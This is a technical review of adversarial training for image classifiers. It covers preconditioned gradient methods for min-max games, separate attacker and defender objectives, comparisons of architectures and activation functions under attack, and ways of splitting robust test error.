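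*Exploiting hidden structures in non-convex games for convergence to Nash equilibrium* introduces preconditioned hidden gradient descent, which multiplies the parameter gradient by the pseudo-inverse $(J^\top J)^+$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of a player's outputs with respect to its parameters. If $J$ has full row rank, each step changes the outputs by about $-\gamma g$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $g$ is the gradient with respect to the outputs, as if the player were adjusting them directly. With infinitely small steps, the outputs never move farther from the latent equilibrium if the latent game is convex-concave.

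In the toy game with $u=\theta_1^3-3\theta_1+\theta_2$, ordinary descent on the robust loss moves $u$ towards 3 at a speed proportional to $(3\theta_1^2-3)^2+1$. Preconditioning removes this factor, which is 10 at the start and close to 1 near the end. The version without $\theta_2$ still has a trap at $\theta=-1$ after preconditioning. The correction there divides by $3\theta^2-3$, so the steps grow without limit as $\theta$ approaches $-1$.

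The paper's convergence theorems rule out such traps by assuming that the singular values of $J$ stay between two positive constants at every parameter setting. The guarantee then depends on the latent game:

- If it is strongly convex-concave and the gradients are exact, the players converge to equilibrium exponentially fast.
- If it is strongly convex-concave and the gradients are noisy, the expected squared distance to equilibrium shrinks like $1/t$ after $t$ steps.
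- If it is only convex-concave, the guarantee covers the average of the outputs over the run. There is no efficient general way to find parameters that produce this average.

A standard classifier violates the assumption on $J$. If all its weights are zero, every image produces the same hidden activations, so small parameter changes cannot adjust the scores of different images independently. Even where $J$ has full rank, the correction is computationally demanding. For the 500,000 training scores of CIFAR-10, $JJ^\top$ has $2.5\times10^{11}$ entries, which take up about a terabyte in single precision.

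The experiments used small games in which the players adjusted the inputs to fixed networks, not the weights. In a regularised version of matching pennies, ordinary and preconditioned descent both reached the equilibrium, but preconditioned descent was faster. In the other game, 30 players each chose a probability of going to a bar, using five control variables. Over 100 random starts, preconditioned descent converged and ordinary descent failed to reach the equilibrium.

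Ordinary gradient steps can sometimes follow the latent problem without a correction. *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence* (Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies a single learner facing a changing sequence of losses, possibly chosen by an adversary. Each loss is convex in the outputs $q(\theta)$, but the learner does not know the map $q$. The main condition is that $(JJ^\top)^{-1}$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $q$, can be written as a function of the outputs and is the second-derivative matrix of some convex function $R$. For example, if $q(\theta)=\theta^2$ with $\theta>0$, then $JJ^\top=4\theta^2=4q$, and $R(q)=\tfrac14(q\log q-q)$ has the required second derivative, $1/(4q)$.

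Under this condition and some smoothness assumptions, the learner's regret (its total loss minus that of the best fixed choice) grows at most like $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds, as it does for convex losses. Barakat and colleagues also constructed a map that violates the condition and a sequence of losses for which regret grows in proportion to $T$. Their theory requires $q$ to be one-to-one, which excludes networks whose hidden units can swap places without changing the outputs.

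### Regularisation and a weaker condition

Both test games for preconditioned descent included regularisation that made the latent game strongly convex for each player in its own output. In a min-max game, this means adding a penalty on the minimiser's output and subtracting one on the maximiser's. The payoff $uv$, for instance, becomes

$$uv+\tfrac\mu2(u^2-v^2).$$

If the players control $u$ and $v$ directly, each step of simultaneous GDA now multiplies the squared distance from the origin by $(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\mu=0.1$, the distance shrinks by about 39% every 100 steps, whereas the players spiral outwards without the penalties.

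The penalties can also move the solution. The game $(u-1)v$ has its saddle point at $(1,0)$. The same penalties move it to

$$\Big(\frac1{1+\mu^2},\ \frac{-\mu}{1+\mu^2}\Big),$$

which is about $(0.99,-0.10)$ for $\mu=0.1$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$ for $\mu=1$. In the matching-pennies test the equilibrium stayed at equal probabilities, so the test did not show this cost. Regularisation also cannot repair a Jacobian that loses rank. The latent game in the cubic toy example is already strongly convex-concave, but training still gets stuck at $\theta=-1$.

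The condition of Diakonikolas and colleagues is weaker because it doesn't require a convex-concave game, even close to the solution. But it guarantees only a stationary point. Take

$$f(x,y)=-0.05x^2+xy+0.05y^2.$$

With $F=(\nabla_xf,-\nabla_yf)$ and $r^2=x^2+y^2$, the inner product in the condition is $-0.1r^2$ and $\|F\|^2=1.01r^2$, so the condition holds with $\rho\approx0.198$, below the limit of about $0.249$. Their version of extragradient converges to the origin, where either player would gain by moving alone. The theory also places no limits on the players' choices, whereas adversarial training limits the perturbations.

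### Separate objectives for attacker and defender

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) propose in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the attacker and defender should optimise different functions. The defender wants the network to label attacked images correctly, but the error on each image is either 0 or 1 and gives no useful gradient. Training therefore uses the cross-entropy instead, which is an upper bound on the error if the logarithm has base 2. Lowering this bound is a sensible aim for the defender, but an attacker can raise it without causing an error.

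In their ten-class example, one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and another class 0.51. With natural logarithms, the cross-entropy is 2.21 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first perturbation, although only the second makes the network mislabel the image.

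In the proposed method, BETA (best targeted attack), the attacker instead maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It runs one attack for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If every attack finds its maximum, the largest difference is positive exactly when some perturbation makes a wrong class score higher than the correct one. The defender then minimises the cross-entropy on the perturbed input.

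If the attack finds the exact maximum, the usual formulation can still guarantee robustness for some images. When a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least 0.69. If no perturbation can raise the loss that far, none can make the network mislabel the image. Robey and colleagues' conclusion that the formulation "voids all guarantees" of robustness is therefore too strong in this case. The two objectives can lead to different conclusions only for images whose worst-case loss reaches 0.69, which are common on CIFAR-10.

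With two classes, the cross-entropy $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ depends only on the score difference $z$, which is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) replace the attacker's loss $\ell(z)$ with $-\ell(-z)$. Both losses decrease as $z$ grows, so an exact attack finds the same perturbation with either, but a gradient attack may not. At $z=10$, the slope of the cross-entropy has size 0.00005, while that of the replacement is almost 1. The attack therefore no longer stalls on images that the network classifies confidently.

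Mianjy and Arora prove that training two-layer networks with this attack converges at any width and from any starting point. They assume the data are linearly separable, so a linear classifier could label the unaltered training data correctly.

Separate objectives also change what counts as a solution, because the earlier definitions of a saddle point and a minimax point assume a single payoff. Training with BETA still treats the perturbation as fixed, but Danskin's theorem no longer justifies this, even if the attack is exact, because the perturbation does not maximise the loss that the defender minimises.

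Robey and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested each under five attacks. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy across those attacks, both for the checkpoint with the best validation performance and for the last checkpoint. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training with a tunable trade-off parameter.

| Training | Unaltered images, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
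|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

With ten steps, BETA's advantage over PGD is 4.7 points at the end of training but only 0.7 points at the best checkpoint. BETA also runs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10, while PGD training runs one. The five attacks did not include the full AutoAttack suite.

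Robey and colleagues think the results suggest that the wrong attack objective causes robust overfitting, and Robey again argues for separate objectives in his thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). The attack objective is unlikely to be the only cause. In an experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues on handwritten 2s and 7s, changing the optimiser was enough to avoid robust overfitting, although with two classes an exact attack finds the same perturbation under both objectives.

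When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 points of AutoAttack on nine leading RobustBench models, with only 30 steps and one start. A targeted version of PGD already included in AutoAttack was at least as strong as BETA on all nine with the same number of steps and starts.

### Proofs, small tests and practical scale

Two of these approaches have a proof that training reaches a better solution. Convex training finds the best network in its restricted set, and preconditioned descent finds the latent equilibrium. Neither proof covers image classifiers of practical size, because the one for convex training requires too many activation patterns and the one for preconditioned descent requires a Jacobian that is well-conditioned everywhere. Warin's theorem is only about what a network can represent.

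Of the small tests, the one with 600 images of birds and ships is the most relevant to adversarial training. It suggests that back-propagation missed a better solution for the same data and perturbation limit. Ordinary gradient steps failed similarly in the games with preconditioned descent, but those games used fixed networks and no images.

Only BETA has results on the full CIFAR-10 dataset with a standard deep network. Most of its gain comes from avoiding the decline late in training, and early stopping already prevents much of that decline. BETA also changes the attacker's objective, so the gain does not show that training found a better solution to the original min-max problem.

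## How much does robustness differ between architectures in experiments?

Researchers can also keep the standard min-max objective and change only the network. Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network for MNIST's handwritten digits, with layers of two and four filters followed by 64 fully connected units. They trained it against PGD with $\varepsilon=0.3$, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and then repeatedly doubled the size of its layers.

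Under min-max training, small networks gave every image the same label, although ordinary training made them accurate classifiers. A constant label is right for about one digit in ten, and no attack can change it. The network used for the main MNIST results was four doublings larger, with 32 and 64 filters in its convolutional layers and 1,024 units in its fully connected layer. It correctly labelled 98.8% of unaltered test images, and 89.3% under a PGD attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

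### Twenty architectures with one training recipe

Mądry and colleagues varied the size of one design. *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared 20 designs, including convolutional networks and transformers. A convolutional filter combines only neighbouring pixels, whereas a transformer cuts the image into square patches. Its attention layers update each patch with a weighted mix of the others, using weights that depend on the patches' content.

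All 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 against PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. They shared an optimiser (AdamW), a learning-rate schedule, a data augmentation method, a batch size of 128 and a length of 100 passes through the data. Liu and colleagues then attacked each network in several ways:

- PGD and AutoAttack with the $\ell_\infty$ limit used in training
- PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5
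- PGD with an $\ell_1$ limit of 40

The last column of the table counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under every attack. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | PGD, $\ell_2$ | PGD, $\ell_1$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | 12.40 | 75.99 | 38.18 | 35.77 | 46.14 | 33.54 |
| CoAtNet | 16.99 | 77.73 | 39.85 | 33.80 | 42.30 | 32.17 |
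| ViT | 9.78 | 78.76 | 38.00 | 30.86 | 39.27 | 29.24 |
| CPVT | 9.49 | 78.57 | 36.73 | 30.15 | 39.22 | 28.47 |
| ViTAE | 23.18 | 75.42 | 33.22 | 29.67 | 40.02 | 28.13 |
| MLP-Mixer | 0.68 | 62.86 | 31.81 | 29.27 | 36.50 | 27.42 |
| PoolFormer | 11.39 | 73.66 | 38.93 | 28.84 | 34.32 | 27.36 |
| CCT | 3.76 | 81.23 | 40.97 | 28.29 | 34.59 | 26.82 |
| VGG | 14.72 | 84.30 | 41.66 | 26.78 | 31.48 | 25.32 |
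| Swin Transformer | 27.42 | 80.44 | 41.31 | 26.58 | 30.47 | 25.04 |
| LeViT | 6.67 | 77.10 | 39.87 | 26.28 | 29.58 | 25.04 |
| MobileViT | 5.00 | 77.52 | 41.50 | 26.96 | 29.35 | 24.41 |
| BoTNet | 18.82 | 80.76 | 42.95 | 25.84 | 27.38 | 23.15 |
| WideResNet | 55.85 | 89.54 | 44.13 | 22.55 | 23.68 | 20.88 |
| DenseNet | 1.12 | 83.23 | 44.02 | 22.55 | 21.87 | 19.48 |
| PreActResNet | 23.50 | 87.96 | 45.81 | 18.60 | 16.46 | 15.11 |
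| CeiT | 5.56 | 71.55 | 28.02 | 15.31 | 16.77 | 14.35 |
| ResNet | 23.52 | 87.92 | 45.40 | 17.52 | 15.90 | 14.32 |
| ResNeXt | 9.12 | 87.12 | 42.66 | 15.07 | 13.64 | 12.18 |
| CvT | 19.54 | 73.76 | 33.67 | 12.75 | 9.25 | 8.76 |

Changing the attacks used to measure robustness almost reverses the ranking of architectures. Under AutoAttack, the six purely convolutional networks (VGG, DenseNet, WideResNet, ResNet, PreActResNet and ResNeXt) take six of the top seven places, and BoTNet, a residual network with some attention layers, takes the other. When the ranking counts all attacks, five of the six convolutional networks fall into the bottom seven, and PVTv2, CoAtNet and ViT lead.

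The $\ell_2$ attack accounts for most of this reversal, since each network's score under all attacks is at most four points below its score under that attack alone. An $\ell_\infty$ attack can change all 3,072 pixel values of an image, but each by only 8/255. An $\ell_1$ limit of 40 lets an attacker move 40 values from one end of the range to the other, and an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.5 allows two such changes. The networks never trained on such large changes to individual values.

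Liu and colleagues conclude that transformers often generalise better to attacks, and they suspect that convolutional networks overfit the $\ell_\infty$ attack used in training. Their conclusion depends on counting attacks that the training objective leaves out. The convolutional networks did better against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which are the relevant ones for the min-max problem that the networks were trained to solve. CeiT and CvT, which also use attention, did poorly whether or not the other attacks are counted.

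The number of parameters explains little of the difference. Liu and colleagues compared three pairs of similar size, and in each pair the network that does better under all attacks does worse under AutoAttack:

| Pair | Parameters (millions) | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt / ViT | 9.12 / 9.78 | 42.66 / 38.00 | 12.18 / 29.24 |
| ResNet / ViTAE | 23.52 / 23.18 | 45.40 / 33.22 | 14.32 / 28.13 |
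| DenseNet / MLP-Mixer | 1.12 / 0.68 | 44.02 / 31.81 | 19.48 / 27.42 |

Liu and colleagues report similar patterns with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training. The shared training recipe may still have suited some designs better than others. Even with ordinary training, ViT reached only 86.73% accuracy on unaltered images, compared with 95.60% for ResNet. They also could not match all the networks in size, because doing so made training collapse.

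Convolutional networks also did better on CIFAR-10 images with natural damage, such as fog and random noise. After adversarial training, WideResNet scored 81.48% on these images, ResNet 79.24% and PVTv2 69.12%. But CoAtNet, ViTAE and some other transformers did better than the convolutional networks on damaged images from ImageNette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

### Is attention the cause?

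Liu and colleagues also changed one part of a network at a time. CoAtNet has four stages, and each of the last three can use either convolution or attention. They trained four versions with between 16.0 and 17.4 million parameters:

| Stages with attention | Unaltered images | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$ | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.14 | 35.59 | 27.64 |
| One | 78.71 | 34.56 | 26.69 |
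| Two | 77.84 | 37.89 | 29.96 |
| Three | 74.25 | 37.27 | 30.30 |

Using three stages of attention in CoAtNet instead of none raises its score under all attacks by 2.7 points, but using only one stage lowers it. Without attention, CoAtNet still scores 13 points higher than ResNet under all attacks and 10 points lower under AutoAttack. Most of the difference between the two architectures must therefore come from other design choices.

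Patch size is one such choice. When Liu and colleagues cut PVTv2's patches from 4 pixels across to 1, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 75.99% to 87.50%. AutoAttack accuracy rose from 38.18% to 46.58%, above every network in the main comparison, but accuracy under all attacks fell from 33.54% to 21.10%. A transformer with small patches thus has roughly the same strengths and weaknesses as a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues suggest that small patches make each pixel interact mostly with its neighbours, as convolution does. In ViT, reducing the patch size from 8 to 2 also lowered accuracy under all attacks, from 30.72% to 23.78%, and raised AutoAttack accuracy by only three points.

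Their theoretical explanation is that attention makes the weights sparse, meaning that most are close to zero. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. Give each of $n$ training inputs a random sign $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and find the function in the class $\mathcal F$ whose outputs match the signs best:

$$R(\mathcal F)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

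A class with high complexity can fit noise, so good training results are weaker evidence of good test results. For linear classifiers whose weights satisfy $\|w\|_p\le\Theta$, an attack raises the complexity by at most

$$\varepsilon\,\Theta\,\frac{d^{\,1-1/p}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $d$ is the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, the factor $d^{1-1/p}$ is about 55 when $p=2$ and 1 when $p=1$. Liu and colleagues infer that networks with a small $\ell_1$ norm, which tend to be sparse, should generalise better under attack, and they extend the bound to a simple attention block.

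This explanation does not fit the results well. The extra term is $\varepsilon$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm the constraint allows, divided by $\sqrt n$, and $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ is the damage an $\ell_\infty$ attack can do to a linear classifier. The theory therefore concerns $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but the transformers' advantage appears under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. The sparsity measure is also only loosely related to the $\ell_1$ norm. It is the share of weights smaller than 1% of the largest one, so a single very large weight can make a network look sparse.

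Liu and colleagues tested the sparsity explanation directly by adding an $\ell_1$ penalty to ResNet's training. Accuracy under all attacks rose by only about two points, while ResNet trails some transformers by 10 to 20. Stronger penalties lowered accuracy on unaltered images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the share of near-zero weights was 0.95 for ViT and 0.92 for ResNet, compared with 0.65 and 0.15 on CIFAR-10. ViT's lead over ResNet under all attacks was also smaller, at 4.7 points (24.77% to 20.08%) compared with 14.9 on CIFAR-10. The smaller gaps agree with the sparsity explanation, but the two datasets also differ in image size, number of images and number of classes.

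Liu and colleagues also plotted how the loss changed as they moved the trained weights of ResNet and PVTv2 along two directions. They scaled the directions to the size of each network's filters so that large weights would not make the surface look flat. A minimum is sharp if the loss rises quickly around it and flat if the loss rises slowly. After ordinary training, PVTv2's minimum was sharper than ResNet's. Adversarial training made ResNet's minimum sharper and PVTv2's flatter.

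They think this partly explains why PVTv2 generalises better, since earlier work has linked flat minima to good test performance. The evidence is plots for two networks, with no numerical measure of sharpness. ResNet's minimum became sharper, yet ResNet is 7.2 points more accurate than PVTv2 under AutoAttack, so flatness, if it helps, does not help under every attack.

### Width and depth

In the main comparison, DenseNet has 1.12 million parameters and WideResNet has 55.85 million, but their AutoAttack scores differ by 0.11 points. WideResNet is 6.3 points more accurate on unaltered images. Size was decisive for Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks, but in larger networks a different pattern of connections can make up for a fifty-fold difference in parameters.

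Robustness also seems to depend on which stages of a network are wide. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) cites a study of wide residual networks by Huang and colleagues, whose results suggest that making the last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness. The last stage contains most of the weights. In the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the three stages have 160, 320 and 640 filters. A $3\times3$ convolution between two layers of 640 filters has about 3.7 million weights, sixteen times as many as one between layers of 160. Enlarging every stage in the same proportion therefore puts most of the new parameters in the last stage, where, on this evidence, they may reduce robustness.

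Larger networks could also overfit more under attack. For deep networks, earlier upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss grow with width and depth. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds the gap between this complexity and that of the ordinary loss, and the bound need not include width or depth. The proof considers how much the loss on an example can rise when the input moves a given distance, and the bound depends on how varied this amount is across the class of networks.

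Chu also reports a classification experiment on real data in which the gap did not grow sharply with width, depth or the dimension of the data. Neither result means that larger networks generalise as well as smaller ones, because the ordinary complexity may still grow with size, and a network whose loss rises steeply around the training images can have a large gap at any width.

Chu's companion bound on test loss is weak for images. It must allow for a distance between training data and new data that shrinks like $N^{-1/n}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $n$ is the number of input values in each. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, this factor is about 0.996, compared with 0.004 for the usual rate of $1/\sqrt N$.

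### The curvature of the activation function

Smooth activations bend gradually where a ReLU has its kink, and the maximum size of their second derivative, $\max|\sigma''|$, measures how sharp the bend is. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied this number with a family of activations called RCT-AF. Its first two members are

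$$\frac1\alpha\ln\big(1+e^{\alpha x}\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},$$

which bend most at zero, with second derivatives of $\alpha/4$ and $\alpha/2$. A third, more complicated member reaches $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, each approaches a ReLU.

Yu and colleagues trained 150 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one for each whole number $\alpha$ from 1 to 50 and each of the family's three members. They used DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with extra data augmentation, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. The three members gave different results at equal $\alpha$ but nearly the same results at equal $\max|\sigma''|$, as long as $\max|\sigma''|$ was below 15. Robust accuracy rose until $\max|\sigma''|$ reached about 4, was highest between 4 and 10, and then fell.

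The following table compares common activations with RCT-AF, which Yu and colleagues set to a maximum second derivative of 7.

| Activation | $\max\lvert\sigma''\rvert$ | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| RCT-AF, first member | 7.0 | 86.65% | 54.57% |
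| RCT-AF, second member | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| RCT-AF, third member | 7.0 | 86.08% | 54.49% |

The best RCT-AF network's robust accuracy is 3.1 points higher than GELU's and 3.4 points higher than ReLU's. Smoothness alone improves robustness little, since GELU beats ReLU by only 0.3 points and Swish and ELU do worse. Curvature does not explain every difference either. ELU curves slightly more sharply than GELU, but its robust accuracy is 8.6 points lower.

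Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in three variations:

- A wider network: WideResNet-28-10 reached slightly higher robust accuracy than ResNet-18 under TRADES, with its peak in the same range.
- Other training methods: TRADES and DKL, another variant of adversarial training, gave the same rise and fall as DAJAT.
- Another dataset: the peak stayed between 4 and 10 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

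The range therefore holds for two residual networks, three training methods and two similar datasets. Each setting was trained only once, so small differences between neighbouring values may be due to chance. The evidence for a decline above 10 comes mainly from the second and third members, because the first reaches only 12.5 at $\alpha=50$.

To explain the decline, Yu and colleagues calculate how curvature in the activation affects curvature in the loss. Take a network with one hidden layer, output $f$, target $y$ and loss $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$. Suppose a hidden unit with total input $z$ and output weight $a$ receives the value $x$ through one of its incoming weights. The second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

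$$\big(a\,\sigma'(z)\,x\big)^2+(f-y)\,a\,\sigma''(z)\,x^2.$$

The second term is proportional to $\sigma''$ and to the network's error. In adversarial training, errors stay large for longer, so a sharply bent activation can make the loss surface sharper. Yu and colleagues found that the typical size of these second derivatives in ResNet-18 networks was smallest when $\max|\sigma''|$ was between 4 and 10. They trained those networks without an adversary, so this result supports the explanation only indirectly.

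Yu and colleagues argue that results are poor below $\alpha=4$ because a gently bent activation limits what the network can express. This cannot be literally true within one member of the family, because a unit with $\alpha=28$, incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$ computes the same function as a unit with $\alpha=4$, incoming weights $7w$ and outgoing weight $a/7$. Changing $\alpha$ therefore does not change the set of functions that the network can represent, but it does change the size of the weights that training has to reach, and so the effect of any penalty on large weights. Valentim and colleagues cite work on residual networks that similarly found that the benefit of an activation function depends on other training choices, such as weight decay.

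### Searching for robust architectures

An automated search can try architectures that no one would design by hand. Many such searches train every candidate adversarially. This takes a lot of computation and, according to Valentim and colleagues, makes it hard to tell how much the architecture itself contributes to robustness. Their method, NERO-Net, evolves convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 using only ordinary training. In each generation, it randomly changes the layers, their settings and their connections, trains the resulting networks and keeps the best.

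To score a network, the search combines its accuracy $C$ on unaltered images with $A$, the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under FGSM:

$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{C\,A}{C+\beta^2A}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a network with $C=0.9$ and $A=0.1$ scores 0.18, while one with $C=0.6$ and $A=0.4$ scores 0.48. A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to unaltered images. The search uses $C$ alone until the average score passes a threshold, so that workable designs can emerge first.

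In early trials, the search sometimes selected networks that gave nearly every image the same label, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks did. An attack rarely changes the labels these networks give, so $A$ is close to 1. Valentim and colleagues therefore penalise any network that assigns more than 90% of the images to one of the ten classes.

The best network reached 87% accuracy on unaltered images and 33% under FGSM. Longer ordinary training raised these figures to 93% and 47%. Valentim and colleagues take this as a sign of inherent robustness, but FGSM is a weak test. They chose it partly because stronger attacks would have reduced every candidate's accuracy to almost zero, so the search could not have distinguished between them. Selecting for accuracy under FGSM can also favour networks whose gradients mislead a single-step attack, a problem known as gradient masking.

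After adversarial training, the network found by the search scored about 40% under AutoAttack, while the six hand-designed convolutional networks of Liu and colleagues scored between 41.66% and 45.81%. The two studies used different set-ups, but their results don't suggest that the search found a design better suited to adversarial training.

### How architecture compares with training

Architecture seems to affect robustness less than the choice between ordinary and adversarial training does. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured how far CIFAR-10 images lie from the boundary at which a network's answer changes. They used an ordinarily trained and an adversarially trained version of each of two networks, a ResNet-50 and a much deeper WideResNet-70. For 100 test images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes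 the answer, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions.

Training method affected the distance to the decision boundary and the boundary's curvature far more than architecture did. In one pair of networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.25% to 90.83%. Based on the measured distances, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length 0.5 in the closest direction would reduce accuracy to 0% for the ordinary network and 65.4% for the adversarially trained one. In the tenth direction, a perturbation of the same length would reduce accuracy to 0% and 87.2%, respectively.

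Paiton and colleagues also found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. This does not contradict the sharper minimum that Liu and colleagues saw in ResNet, because Paiton and colleagues changed the image and kept the weights fixed, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the weights.

Paiton and colleagues compared only two architectures on CIFAR-10, both residual networks, so their result does not rule out larger differences between residual networks and transformers. However, the results of Liu and colleagues also suggest that architecture affects robustness less than adversarial training does. The accuracy of their adversarially trained networks under AutoAttack ranges from 28.02% to 45.81%, a spread of about 18 points, while RobustBench lists 0.00% for a conventionally trained network.

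Robustness also depends on the details of adversarial training. Liu and colleagues' WideResNet scored 44.13% under AutoAttack, and RobustBench lists 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network from 2017, which was also trained against PGD with the same perturbation limit. Yu and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with DAJAT and using an ordinary ReLU, reached 51.37%, six points more than Liu and colleagues' larger ResNet. Replacing the ReLU with a better activation added another 3.4 points.

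The top RobustBench model in Bunzel's compilation scores 75.28%, which is 29 points above the best network of Liu and colleagues. This gap is larger than the range among their 20 architectures. However, RobustBench ranks finished models, whose developers chose the architecture, training data, training method and amount of computation together, so the ranking cannot show how much of the gap comes from the architecture.

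## Are those differences caused by the solution reached?

Two architectures can differ in robust test accuracy even if training solved the min-max problem equally well for both. There is good evidence that training can miss a robust solution that a very narrow network can represent. For networks of practical size, most of the evidence concerns how well a solution carries over to new images, and test accuracy alone does not separate this from how well training solved the min-max problem.

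### Splitting the robust test error

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. For a network trained against PGD and tested with a stronger attack, it splits into

$$E^{\text{strong}}_{\text{test}}=E^{\text{PGD}}_{\text{train}}+\big(E^{\text{PGD}}_{\text{test}}-E^{\text{PGD}}_{\text{train}}\big)+\big(E^{\text{strong}}_{\text{test}}-E^{\text{PGD}}_{\text{test}}\big).$$

The first term on the right is the robust training error. The first bracket is the increase in error on new images, and the second is the error that PGD misses. The following numbers are invented:

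| | Narrow network | Wide network |
|---|---|---|
| Robust training error under PGD | 31% | 20% |
| Increase on test images | 16 points | 25 points |
| Error that PGD misses | 3 points | 4 points |
| Robust test error under the stronger attack | 50% | 49% |

The wide network fits the attacked training images 11 points better, but its test error is only 1 point lower. The two solutions would look about equally good from the last row alone.

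The narrow network may be unable to represent a better solution than the one training reached, so even the 11-point difference does not show that training missed a better solution. To show that, a researcher has to find better parameters for the same network.

Changing the activation function of a real network produces a similar pattern. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon=8/255$ and measured robust error with AutoAttack. SiLU is another name for Swish, and Mish is a similar smooth function.

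| Activation | Training error | Test error | Test error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10.7% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| Mish | 5.3% | 59.8% | 53.7% |
| SiLU | 5.6% | 60.0% | 53.7% |
| GELU | 3.2% | 61.1% | 56.7% |

The smooth activations lower the training error by 5 to 7.5 points but the test error by only 2 to 3. Each test error is measured on 1,000 images and has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test gains are uncertain.

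A weak attack can greatly underestimate robust error. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.4$. Its robust test error was 8.58% under PGD, 15.18% under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and 19.58% under Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so the higher error it produced is a sign of gradient masking. Their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed no such sign, with errors of 55.00%, 57.26% and 50.59% under the same three attacks.

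### Training under large perturbation limits

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues asked whether a larger $\varepsilon$ makes the outer minimisation harder. They illustrate this with a single weight $\theta$, an input $x=1$ and the loss $\log(1+e^{\theta x})$, which falls as $\theta$ decreases. The adversary may change $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$, so it sets $x$ to $1+\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1-\varepsilon$ when $\theta$ is negative. The slope of the robust loss therefore jumps from $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ to $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ at $\theta=0$.

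With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the slope is 0.2 just left of zero and 0.8 just right of it, so descent moves through zero to negative values, as it should. With $\varepsilon=1.2$, the slopes are $-0.1$ and $1.1$, so the robust loss is lowest at $\theta=0$, where the model ignores its input. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues prove that a linear classifier always ends up ignoring its input if $\varepsilon$ is large enough. A constant answer is then the best linear solution, so training has not failed.

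The theorem doesn't apply to deep networks, but the jumps in slope do. If the loss is smooth before the attack, the gradients of the robust loss at two parameter settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ can differ by as much as

$$L_{\theta\theta}\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\varepsilon L_{\theta x},$$

where $L_{\theta\theta}$ and $L_{\theta x}$ bound how fast the parameter gradient changes with the parameters and with the input. The second term does not shrink as the two settings approach each other, because the worst perturbation can switch abruptly. Gradient descent with a fixed small step may therefore never reach a point where the gradient vanishes.

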